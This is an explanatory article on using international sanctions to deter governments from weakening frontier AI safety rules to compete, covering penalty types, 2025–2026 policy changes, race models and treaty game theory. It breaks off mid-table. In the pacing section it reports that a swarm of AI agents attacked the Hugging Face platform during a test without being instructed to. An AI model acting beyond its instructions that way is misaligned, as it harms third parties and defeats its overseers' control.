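# International sanctions against countries that weaken AI safety standards to compete

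## What would it mean to sanction a country for weakening AI safety?

Sanctions are penalties, mostly economic, that governments use to change the behaviour of a foreign state, firm or person. Governments have imposed them over wars, nuclear programmes and human rights abuses. The question here is whether the threat of sanctions could also stop a government from relaxing its AI safety rules to get ahead of a rival.

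Country A requires the developers of its most capable AI models to let outside experts test each model for dangerous abilities before release. A company in Country B, A's main rival, then releases a clearly better model. Within weeks, A's government exempts its leading developer from testing for eighteen months, and ministers tell reporters that the country cannot accept the delay. A's trading partners, which require similar tests, meet to consider a response. They could put tariffs on A's exports, stop selling it chipmaking equipment, or keep the developer's untested models out of their markets. They could also do nothing, and perhaps drop their own tests.

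The testing rule in this story is an *AI safety standard*, a rule or practice that a state requires of AI developers to limit severe harm. Other examples are incident reporting and limits on training. Such rules mostly concern *frontier AI*, the most capable systems at a given time, which are often identified by the amount of computation used to train them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most of them start from a threshold for training computation. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The treaty proposals tend to set lower thresholds, in one case 10²¹. Developers whose models exceed the threshold have duties to test the model, keep it secure and govern the company properly.

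*Competitive weakening* means repealing, delaying, granting exemptions from or not enforcing such standards to gain on rival countries. The definition includes motive, which is hard to prove. Governments often drop bad rules, and A's ministers could argue that the tests were never much good. They could point to Scholefield and colleagues, who describe the testing of AI models as an immature science in which a change of prompt can shift the results significantly, and who cite the British government's own AI institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. A standard can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. Better algorithms reduce the computation that a given ability requires, so a threshold that nobody revises lets through increasingly capable models. One proposal in the review would have states meet at least once a year to reset the threshold, and other researchers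 want it revised as often as every couple of months.

The state or coalition that imposes a sanction is the *sender*, and the state it aims at is the *target*. If A's partners had announced beforehand that they would cut off A's access to their markets over an exemption, they would have been attempting *deterrence*, which is preventing an act by threat. Once the exemption is in force, the same threat becomes *compellence*, because A now has to publicly stop or reverse something it has already begun. By then, its developer may also have trained a model, which no penalty can undo. The League of Nations tried deterrence and then compellence in the 1930s. Its Covenant threatened economic sanctions against members that went to war in breach of its terms. Italy still invaded Ethiopia in 1935, so the League imposed sanctions to make it stop. The sanctions excluded oil, and the League lifted them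 in 1936 after Italy had conquered Ethiopia.

### The kinds of penalty

| Penalty | What A's partners would do | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and import bans | Tax or refuse A's goods, whether or not they have to do with AI | A's exporters and their workers; importers and consumers in the sender countries |
| Financial restrictions | Freeze assets, or cut A's banks or its AI developer off from payments and investment | A's banks and firms, and often ordinary account holders; banks and investors in the sender countries |
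| Technology denial | Refuse to sell A advanced chips or the machines that make them | A's developers and data centres; the sender's own chip and equipment makers, which lose sales |
| Market exclusion | Refuse AI products from countries that do not meet the standard | A's AI firms; businesses and public bodies in the sender countries that wanted the product |
| Loss of membership rights | Suspend A's vote, or its share of the data and research that an agreement provides | A's government and developers; the other members, which lose A's cooperation |

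Every row in the table includes a loss to the sender. With AI, a partner that shuts out A's new model loses the use of it, and the better the model, the more the partner loses. The penalty therefore hurts the sender most when weakening the standard has given A a better model.

The penalties also differ in whom they hurt in the target country. A tariff on A's wine punishes growers who had no part in the decision. Financial measures can also hurt bystanders. After the United States put pressure on Russia's financial sector over the annexation of Crimea in 2014, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the sanctioned banks, leaving ordinary Russians with cards that no longer worked. Technology denial and market exclusion are more closely tied to the conduct at issue, which is one reason to consider them first for AI.

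They are also the two that overlap with ordinary policy. A partner that bars every untested model, including its own, is applying its product law, and this may affect A even though no one meant to punish it. Countries often use *export controls*, the legal limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad, to keep a rival weak whatever the rival does. Either measure works as a sanction for competitive weakening only if the sender ties it to the target's standards and would ease it if the target restored them.

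### Parties, non-parties and firms

"Sanctioning a country over AI safety" can refer to quite different targets. Suppose first that country A had signed an agreement with its partners to keep pre-release testing. The exemption from testing then breaks that agreement. The agreement can name the penalty in advance, and the other members can take away whatever A gained by joining.

If A never signed anything, it is a *non-party*, and its partners' position is weaker. A has no membership rights to lose and has broken no commitment. Its partners can only withhold trade or technology that they would otherwise have supplied, and they have to justify doing so to a state that never accepted the rule. But leaving non-parties alone is hardly an option. The Toda Peace Institute, criticising an earlier proposal for an AI coalition of democracies, points out that a biological weapon designed with a frontier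 model would threaten people whatever their government's political alignment, and that a failure to control AI would endanger members and non-members alike. It adds that verification and legitimacy will be hard to achieve in a system that excludes large parts of the world. An agreement that penalised only its members would also give a government that expects to be tempted to weaken its standards a good reason to stay out.

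The developer in the story, A's company, has broken no law, because A's government gave it an exemption. A's partners could still fine the company or bar it from their markets, and a firm with customers abroad may be easier to reach than the state behind it. But A's government could make up the loss, and probably would if it regards the company as a national asset. A company can also have a serious accident in a country whose rules are strict and well enforced, so an accident alone is no evidence that the state has weakened its standards.

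### Existing commitments and bills

None of the AI commitments and bills current in December 2026 penalizes any state, and they fall short in different ways.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is a treaty that obliges its parties to manage the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties report their actions to a conference of all the parties, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention provides for no fines or trade measures against a party that falls short. It also excludes national defence, lets parties exclude national security, and mostly does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use. Much of what a government would relax in a race over frontier AI falls under these exclusions.

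The Paris Call of November 2026 is closer to the subject but softer in form, and the Dutch government classes it as a diplomatic statement. In the text published by Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept a collective responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions, and state that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. Even with penalties, the testing promise would be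 difficult to enforce, because a promise to test "where appropriate" is very hard to break.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a promise by companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee overseeing all of it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026), its single page of text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". The text does say that over time "it may make sense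 to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Until Congress or a regulator does so, the accord is not an AI safety standard in the sense used here, because the state requires nothing. If all six companies abandoned it, the United States would not have repealed any rule that another country could point to.

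UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). His appeal binds no country, so none can be penalised for ignoring it, but a resulting framework could include penalties if governments wanted them. A year is a short time to agree on such a framework. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore.

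In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. These are domestic measures, and none of them would penalize a foreign government for permitting what the United States would forbid. If the bill passed, the lack of such a penalty would become conspicuous, because American firms would have to pause advanced AI development while foreign firms would not.

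### The pacing debate

That last difficulty is central to a debate that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, started in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. Under *pacing*, companies would keep training models but take adequate time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

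Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, without being instructed to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

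The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
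- *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

The idea already had support inside the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP followed up on the letter by recommending that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that after the essay appeared, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,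 agreed that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should police itself and noted that the man proposing a slower race was currently winning it. Governments can have the same suspicion of each other, since a country that is behind may see a limit proposed by the leading country as a way to stay ahead.

Enforcement is manageable for the first two steps. An evaluator inside a company can report what it sees, and a government that has made the common standards law can take a company to court. Global coordination has no comparable court. Verification might show that a state had broken its promise to pace AI development, but the other states would still have to decide how to respond. Without a penalty to threaten, they would have little reason to rely on the promise.

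It also matters to the domestic steps. Amodei presents pacing as something that companies could do "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that accepts both statements will pace only while it believes that its rivals are not catching up by cutting corners, so one credible report of cheating abroad could end its restraint.

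The November essay restates the step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", but Amodei's formula leaves a tension between the two. If the United States withholds its best chips however China behaves, it cannot also threaten to withhold them if China weakens its standards. It would need to threaten a further penalty or offer some access that it could later withdraw. Neither was under discussion that autumn. The White House had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but by early October the president had rejected calls to go further, according to the headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

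## Are countries weakening AI safety standards to compete?

Since 2025, several governments have loosened or postponed AI rules and cited competition as a reason. Others have tightened theirs, and the United States has done both.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competitors who all fear a disaster may still cut safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

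A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The variable *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 that don't know how capable either of them is will cut safety until half of their races end in disaster. If both start at complete safety and one cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent, which is worth about 0.01 to it. The cut also adds a 1 percent risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss for either team, so both keep cutting. As safety falls, winning is worth less, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. At *s* = 0.5 the gain from another one-point cut has shrunk to 0.005,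 the same as the loss, and the teams stop.

With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety where that figure is 1 or more. The chance of disaster then changes as follows, with µ = 1 throughout:

| Teams | Enmity | What teams know about capabilities | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Nothing | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | Nothing | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Everything | 67% |

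The last row is surprising. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little in a close race. The harmful knowledge in this model is about capability, and an inspector could in principle confirm that a country keeps its safety rules without revealing how good its AI systems are, so the result does not count against inspections as such.

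If the teams are developers in different countries, a safety standard sets a minimum for *s*, and a government that weakens its standard lowers that minimum for its own team. The model is limited because its teams choose once, cannot make agreements, and lose speed with every precaution.

Newer models drop some of these assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. When the danger is low, both race. When it is intermediate, racing and joint restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the same holds for countries, a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to cut corners on safety could start a race that neither needed.

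Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through it in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a worked scenario, not forecasts. If every lab in the model has to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but may still race, the risk falls only to about 54 percent. This matters for sanctions because countries could keep such a safety rule fully in force and remain in great danger, since the rule would not limit speed.

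### Where governments loosened rules

The clearest case is the United States. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of AI systems that posed risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety to share their safety test results with the government before release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (GigaLaw's *Trump Revokes Biden's Executive Order on Reducing Risks from AI*). On 23 January he signed a replacement, whose stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance" (Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). The new order also told officials to look for anything done under the old one that might "present obstacles to" this policy (National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*).

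This closely fits the definition of competitive weakening because a government repealed a safety duty and gave national advantage as the reason. The loss was modest, however. Chatham House notes that the Biden order had placed minimal binding constraints on model development.

The administration then tried to limit AI regulation by American states. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 advised federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

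The European Union postponed rules instead of repealing them. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the act as part of a programme to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and "lighten the regulatory burdens". The European Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A Cypriot minister called the law "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union" in *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the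 final vote.

The delay mostly does not apply to frontier AI. The EU's AI Office still gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Competition put more pressure on Europe's frontier rules before they became law than afterwards. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and argued for self-regulation, so that European firms could compete in "the global race of AI". Eighteen months earlier, France had proposed bringing such models under the act. In between, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. *Liberal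 Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) uses this history to show that the retreat began before Trump's return to office.

Kraus also tracks changes in diplomatic language. In 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies wrote a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that covered testing for biological threats. The G7's Statement on AI for Prosperity, from June 2025, does not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These changes show a shift in governments' attention, but none of them repealed a rule, and the British institute still tests models.

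### Where rules became stricter

China has been adding AI rules, which complicates the story that strict countries are losing to a lax one. Since August 2023 its rules for generative AI have required security assessments of public services that could sway opinion. Since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content, and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for closer monitoring of AI risks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang's view that China keeps its AI regulation "strategically lenient" to avoid holding back its firms, but her article dates from 2022, before these rules. A better reason to doubt that China's safety standards are strict is that the rules deal mainly with content and public order, so a developer could comply with all of them and still train a model that helps people build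 weapons.

US states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. California passed a frontier AI law in September 2025, New York's governor signed one that December, and Illinois approved another in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared these laws with the European rules and found that they agree on a few core duties: developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks they find.

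In 2024, California's governor vetoed a tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later state bill in the comparison included that requirement. Legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before they became law, though Illinois kept it. So the states have raised the legal minimum from almost nothing to a level that leading companies had already largely accepted.

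The federal government at least partly changed course in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

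On 12 June, the US government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

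This is more control over releases than Biden's order provided. But it is harder to call a safety standard, because a standard sets out in advance what developers must do. Other governments could not easily judge whether Washington was relaxing a policy it applies case by case.

### The case for relaxing a bad rule

Governments that relax a rule often argue that they have cut costs without reducing safety. This argument is strongest for the European delay. The AI Act sets goals for high-risk systems, and technical standards were supposed to show firms how to meet them. The standards were late, and so were the national bodies meant to check compliance. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators gave this as their reason for acting and promised to simplify compliance "without reducing the level of protection". A firm that had to comply in August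 2026 would have had to guess what the standards would require and perhaps redo the work later, spending money without making anyone safer. The same law also tightened one rule by banning AI systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent.

Some critics think the EU changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act over-regulates high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", because the EU delayed the excessive demands without removing them. On her view, a partner that punished the EU for the delay would be defending a rule that should never have been written that way.

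A more ambitious argument is that staying ahead is itself a safety policy, because the leader can set the rules later. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and denies that it works even on its own terms. He argues that leads do not last, since the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. That was true in early 2025, but if AI now speeds up the development of its successors, as Amodei argues, a lead of a few months could widen.

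Abiri also argues that good regulation helps innovation. One of his examples is a study which found that financial start-ups raised 15 percent more money in a regulatory "sandbox", where regulators let firms try out products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The finding therefore supports flexible regulation more than strict regulation. His warning that a model built in haste also endangers the country that built it does not depend on such studies. It resembles the Toda Peace Institute's point about shared danger.

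A coalition that wanted to penalise weakening would need to distinguish bad rules from inconvenient ones. It could start by asking what replaced the rule. The EU postponed its high-risk duties but kept them. The US revoked a binding federal duty in January 2025 and has not replaced it with another, and its testing agreements with developers are voluntary. The EU's explanation for the delay will be much less convincing if the standards are ready in 2027 and it postpones the duties again.

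### Tariff threats against strict rules

So far, governments have used trade threats over digital rules mainly to soften those rules. In February 2025 Trump signed an order planning tariffs and other measures in response to foreign policies, such as digital services taxes, that harm or discriminate against American companies. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress that the United States could not let foreign discrimination "undermine our competitive advantage" in digital technology. Kraus reports that the administration also lobbied against implementing the AI Act, and that the renamed CAISI was tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

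In August 2025 Trump went further and threatened new tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. Both are penalties a coalition might use to defend AI safety standards.

At least one such threat worked. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A tax is easier to give up than a safety law, though, and the effect of such threats on AI rules is less certain. Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash, industry pressure and worries about growth among the causes of the EU's turn towards competitiveness, but nobody can say how much each contributed. Still, a government can relax a rule because a larger trading partner demands it, even if it has no hope of winning an AI race, and sanctions would then punish it for giving in to another country's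 pressure.

### Races to the bottom in other fields

Economists and political scientists have long studied whether countries compete for investment by weakening their rules, a process known as a race to the bottom. The results are mixed and depend on what the researchers measured.

The evidence for a race to the bottom in labour standards is fairly strong. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, studied 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that when standards fell in some countries, they tended to fall in others. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the written law. Governments often seem to compete by keeping their labour laws but enforcing them less.

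The evidence on environmental rules is less consistent. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) found that American states both tightened and loosened their enforcement of federal pollution laws in response to the states they competed with, whereas a race to the bottom should lead only to loosening. *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods, 2006) did find this one-sided pattern in the enforcement of coal mining rules. *Racing to the Bottom?* (Wheeler, 2001) found that urban air became cleaner in China, Brazil and Mexico while they received large amounts of foreign investment.

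Competition sometimes raises standards. When California set strict limits on car emissions, manufacturers met them to keep selling in a large market, and other states then found it easier to adopt the same limits. The EU hoped the AI Act would have a similar effect, but Chatham House finds that this effect has not yet appeared.

Losing a factory to a laxer neighbour costs a government jobs and taxes, but falling behind in frontier AI may also make it fear for its security, which makes a race more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, that fear means higher enmity. The AI record is also only a few years long, too short for the kind of statistical test these studies used.

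### Documented and feared weakening

In the documented cases, governments weakened AI safety standards openly and lawfully. They repealed a reporting duty, postponed deadlines and removed demanding clauses from bills before they passed. These changes are easy to detect but awkward to punish, because the government had usually broken no promise and could give a respectable reason.

The more dangerous kinds of weakening are feared but have not been observed. No government is publicly known to have waived testing of a model it believed to be dangerous because a rival was about to overtake it. There is also no sign that one country dropping a rule has led others to drop theirs. The US government justified its repeal by the need to lead in AI and did not point to any rule that China had relaxed. Quiet non-enforcement and military exemptions could already be happening without a public record, and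 the labour studies suggest that competition would affect enforcement first.

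## When does the threat of a penalty outweigh the gain from cheating?

A threat of sanctions deters a government only if the government expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Before it loses anything, other countries have to detect the violation, and then they have to impose the penalty. A government that weighs only costs and benefits will therefore comply if

chance of detection × chance that the penalty follows × cost of the penalty > gain from cheating.

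In the following invented example, a government considers breaking an AI safety agreement. The penalty would cost it 300, in any unit.

| Gain from cheating | Chance of detection | Chance that the penalty follows | Expected penalty | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 | Cheats |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 120 | Complies |
| 350 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 120 | Cheats |

If cheating has a 50 percent chance of being detected, and detected cheating has a 50 percent chance of being punished, a penalty three times as large as the gain fails to deter, because the government expects to escape it three times out of four. If the sanctioning countries become more determined and punish 80 percent of the cheating they detect, the same penalty is enough.

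The gain of 350 includes a 5 percent chance of a *decisive lead*, an advantage in AI so large that rivals cannot undo it. If such a lead is worth 5,000, that chance adds 250 to the original gain of 100. The penalty of 300 would then fail to deter cheating even if detection and punishment were certain. At the odds in the table, the senders would need a penalty of more than 875. With a penalty of 300 and the same odds, any chance of a decisive lead above 0.4 percent makes cheating worthwhile.

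Whether the threat outweighs the gain depends on what the target believes. Even good inspectors do not deter a government that wrongly thinks it can hide a training run. The penalty also includes only losses that the target could avoid by complying, so chips that a sender would withhold anyway do not count.

The condition assumes that a cheater keeps its gain after detection. If detection came early enough to eliminate the gain, a government with a 50% chance of being caught would expect to gain only 50, and the weak threat worth 75 would deter it. Early detection can therefore deter cheating as effectively as a heavier penalty.

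The gain from cheating depends on how dangerous a government thinks the race is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence. If both are sufficiently afraid of losing control of it, each pauses out of self-interest and no threat is needed. If they fear a rival's victory more, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but distrust each other, or the leader may pause while the other state races because it sees a chance to overtake. Penalties matter most where a state would gain by racing even if its rival paused. Where distrust is the only obstacle, reliable inspections might be enough.

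### Why senders may not carry out the threat

Within a country, courts can make the chance of punishment high. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, uses the prisoners' dilemma to explain why this is harder between countries. In this game, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. A large enough penalty would make each player prefer to keep the agreement, but no authority above states can collect it. An injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but it cannot make the offender defend itself there or bear the punishment. Other states have to do the punishing, and they may have good reasons not to.

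One reason is that punishing usually harms the punishers too. The economist Scott Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that a huge penalty is therefore hard to make credible, though easy to threaten. A larger violation brings the cheater more, so deterring it takes a stiffer penalty, which also harms the senders more. In the invented example, the senders might raise the penalty from 300 to 875 and find that the target now puts the chance of punishment at 0.3 instead of 0.8. The expected penalty would rise only from 120 to 131.

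Each sender would also prefer to leave the punishing to the others. Suppose ten partners could sanction a country that has dropped its testing rules. Joining the sanctions costs a partner 10 and raises the chance that the target restores the tests by 5 percentage points. Restored tests are worth 100 to each partner, so a partner that joins loses 10 and gains an expected 5, and none of them joins. If all ten joined, each would lose 10 and gain an expected 50. A partner that stays out may also pick up the trade that the others have given up.

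The FAO analyzes a similar case, a treaty among ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Without a treaty, each country's net benefit is 3,800. If all ten reduce pollution as much as is best for the group, each gets 20,000. But if countries are free to leave the treaty, only three stay in it. The three members get 4,600 each, while the seven outsiders enjoy the cleaner environment, spend less and get 6,200 each. If a fourth country joined, its benefit would fall from 6,200 to 5,600. The only punishment for leaving in this version is that the remaining members reduce pollution less. Because doing so is in their own interest, the punishment is credible but also small.

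Finally, both sides may gain if the target's partners lift the sanctions. Suppose the target has already trained a powerful model without tests. Sanctions cannot undo the training, and both sides lose trade while the sanctions last. If the target offers to test its future models, its partners have good reason to accept. The target could foresee this before dropping the rule, which would weaken the threat.

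### Repeated games and self-enforcing treaties

Countries deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later. In the simplest such plan, which game theorists call a *grim strategy*, every country cooperates until one cheats, and after that none ever cooperates again.

In the ten-country example, a country that cheats while the other nine keep their promises earns 36,200 instead of 20,000 in that round, but only 3,800 instead of 20,000 in every later round. It gains 16,200 once and then loses 16,200 each round, so cheating brings no net gain if the government values the next round at least half as much as the present one. According to the FAO, this threshold of one half is the same for any number of countries. More generally, results known as the folk theorems show that patient players who expect to meet again can sustain full cooperation.

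This hopeful result depends on the grim threat, which is hard to believe. After someone cheats, all ten countries would do better by returning to the treaty than by punishing each other forever, and each of them knows this beforehand. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for *renegotiation-proof* treaties. Their punishments make cheating unprofitable but leave the punishers at least as well off as if they forgave the cheater, so the punishers have no reason to call them off.

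The cheater might, for example, have to accept stricter limits for a time while the others relax theirs. Among sanctions, a tariff that raises revenue or an import ban that protects the sender's own AI firms comes closer to this than a chip embargo, which costs the sender's chipmakers sales. But a sender that profits from punishing also has a reason to find violations where there are none.

According to Barrett's results, the folk theorem survives renegotiation with two players, but with three or more it may be impossible to design a self-enforcing treaty that achieves full cooperation. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that, depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or 200 can be few enough.

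Cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve the most, because large gains from cooperating tend to come with a large temptation to let others do the work. The FAO simulated rich countries paying to conserve biological diversity abroad. When conservation was very cheap, as many as 71 countries could sustain full cooperation, but they gained almost nothing over acting separately. When it cost a thousand times as much, the gain from cooperation was large, but only three countries could sustain it.

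These models concern pollution and conservation. One helpful difference with AI is that very few countries can build frontier systems. An agreement between the United States and China alone could, in principle, rest on each country's threat to abandon it if the other cheated. The theory gives less reason for optimism about a broad coalition whose members must share the burden of punishing another country.

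Barrett adds that a state can avoid a penalty for breaking a treaty by leaving it, usually after giving notice. The worst violation a member would plausibly commit is to behave as if it had never joined, so a credible penalty large enough to keep members in will also deter smaller violations. If no such penalty is available, negotiators can still get every country to sign by asking for very little. Such an AI treaty might require only the tests that leading developers already run.

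Reputation may help deter cheating. A state that breaks its word may find it harder to enter later agreements, even if nobody votes for sanctions. But this threat, like every punishment in a repeated game, works only if there are later rounds. A government has much less to fear if it expects to gain a lead so decisive that its rivals can no longer punish it.

A threat is easier to believe when the side making it would want to carry it out anyway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes an equilibrium in which each of two firms holds back as long as the other does, and races forever if the other breaks away. Once a rival is racing, racing is also the firm's best choice over a wide range of risks, so the threat is credible. Secrecy weakens the threat. If a cheater's progress stays hidden until release, the other firm responds late, and the cheater keeps the lead it built in the meantime.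 At intermediate levels of danger, restraint breaks down if this delay exceeds a certain length. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten the delay. The paper suggests that its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### Gan's agreement game

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to a pause in frontier AI development between two countries, a leader and a follower. The danger is a *breakout*, an attempt by one party to gain a lead by breaking the agreement. In this model, breakouts happen in secret. The *response window* usually runs from when a breakout is detected to when a response can no longer undo the advantage. Gan measures it from the start of the breakout, so detection must also happen within the window.

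The game runs as follows:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both countries race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring. Each then either pauses or secretly advances.
3. If only one country advances, the monitoring may reveal it. More monitoring makes an early discovery likelier.
4. If the discovery comes within the response window, the country that paused can restart its own development, which turns the breakout into an ordinary race. If it comes later or not at all, the cheater keeps its advantage.

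Gan values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The two countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out and takes all of it. Developing AI costs a country 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. Before monitoring costs, the payoffs are the same for both countries:

| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It advances, and the other never responds | 20% | 3.2 |
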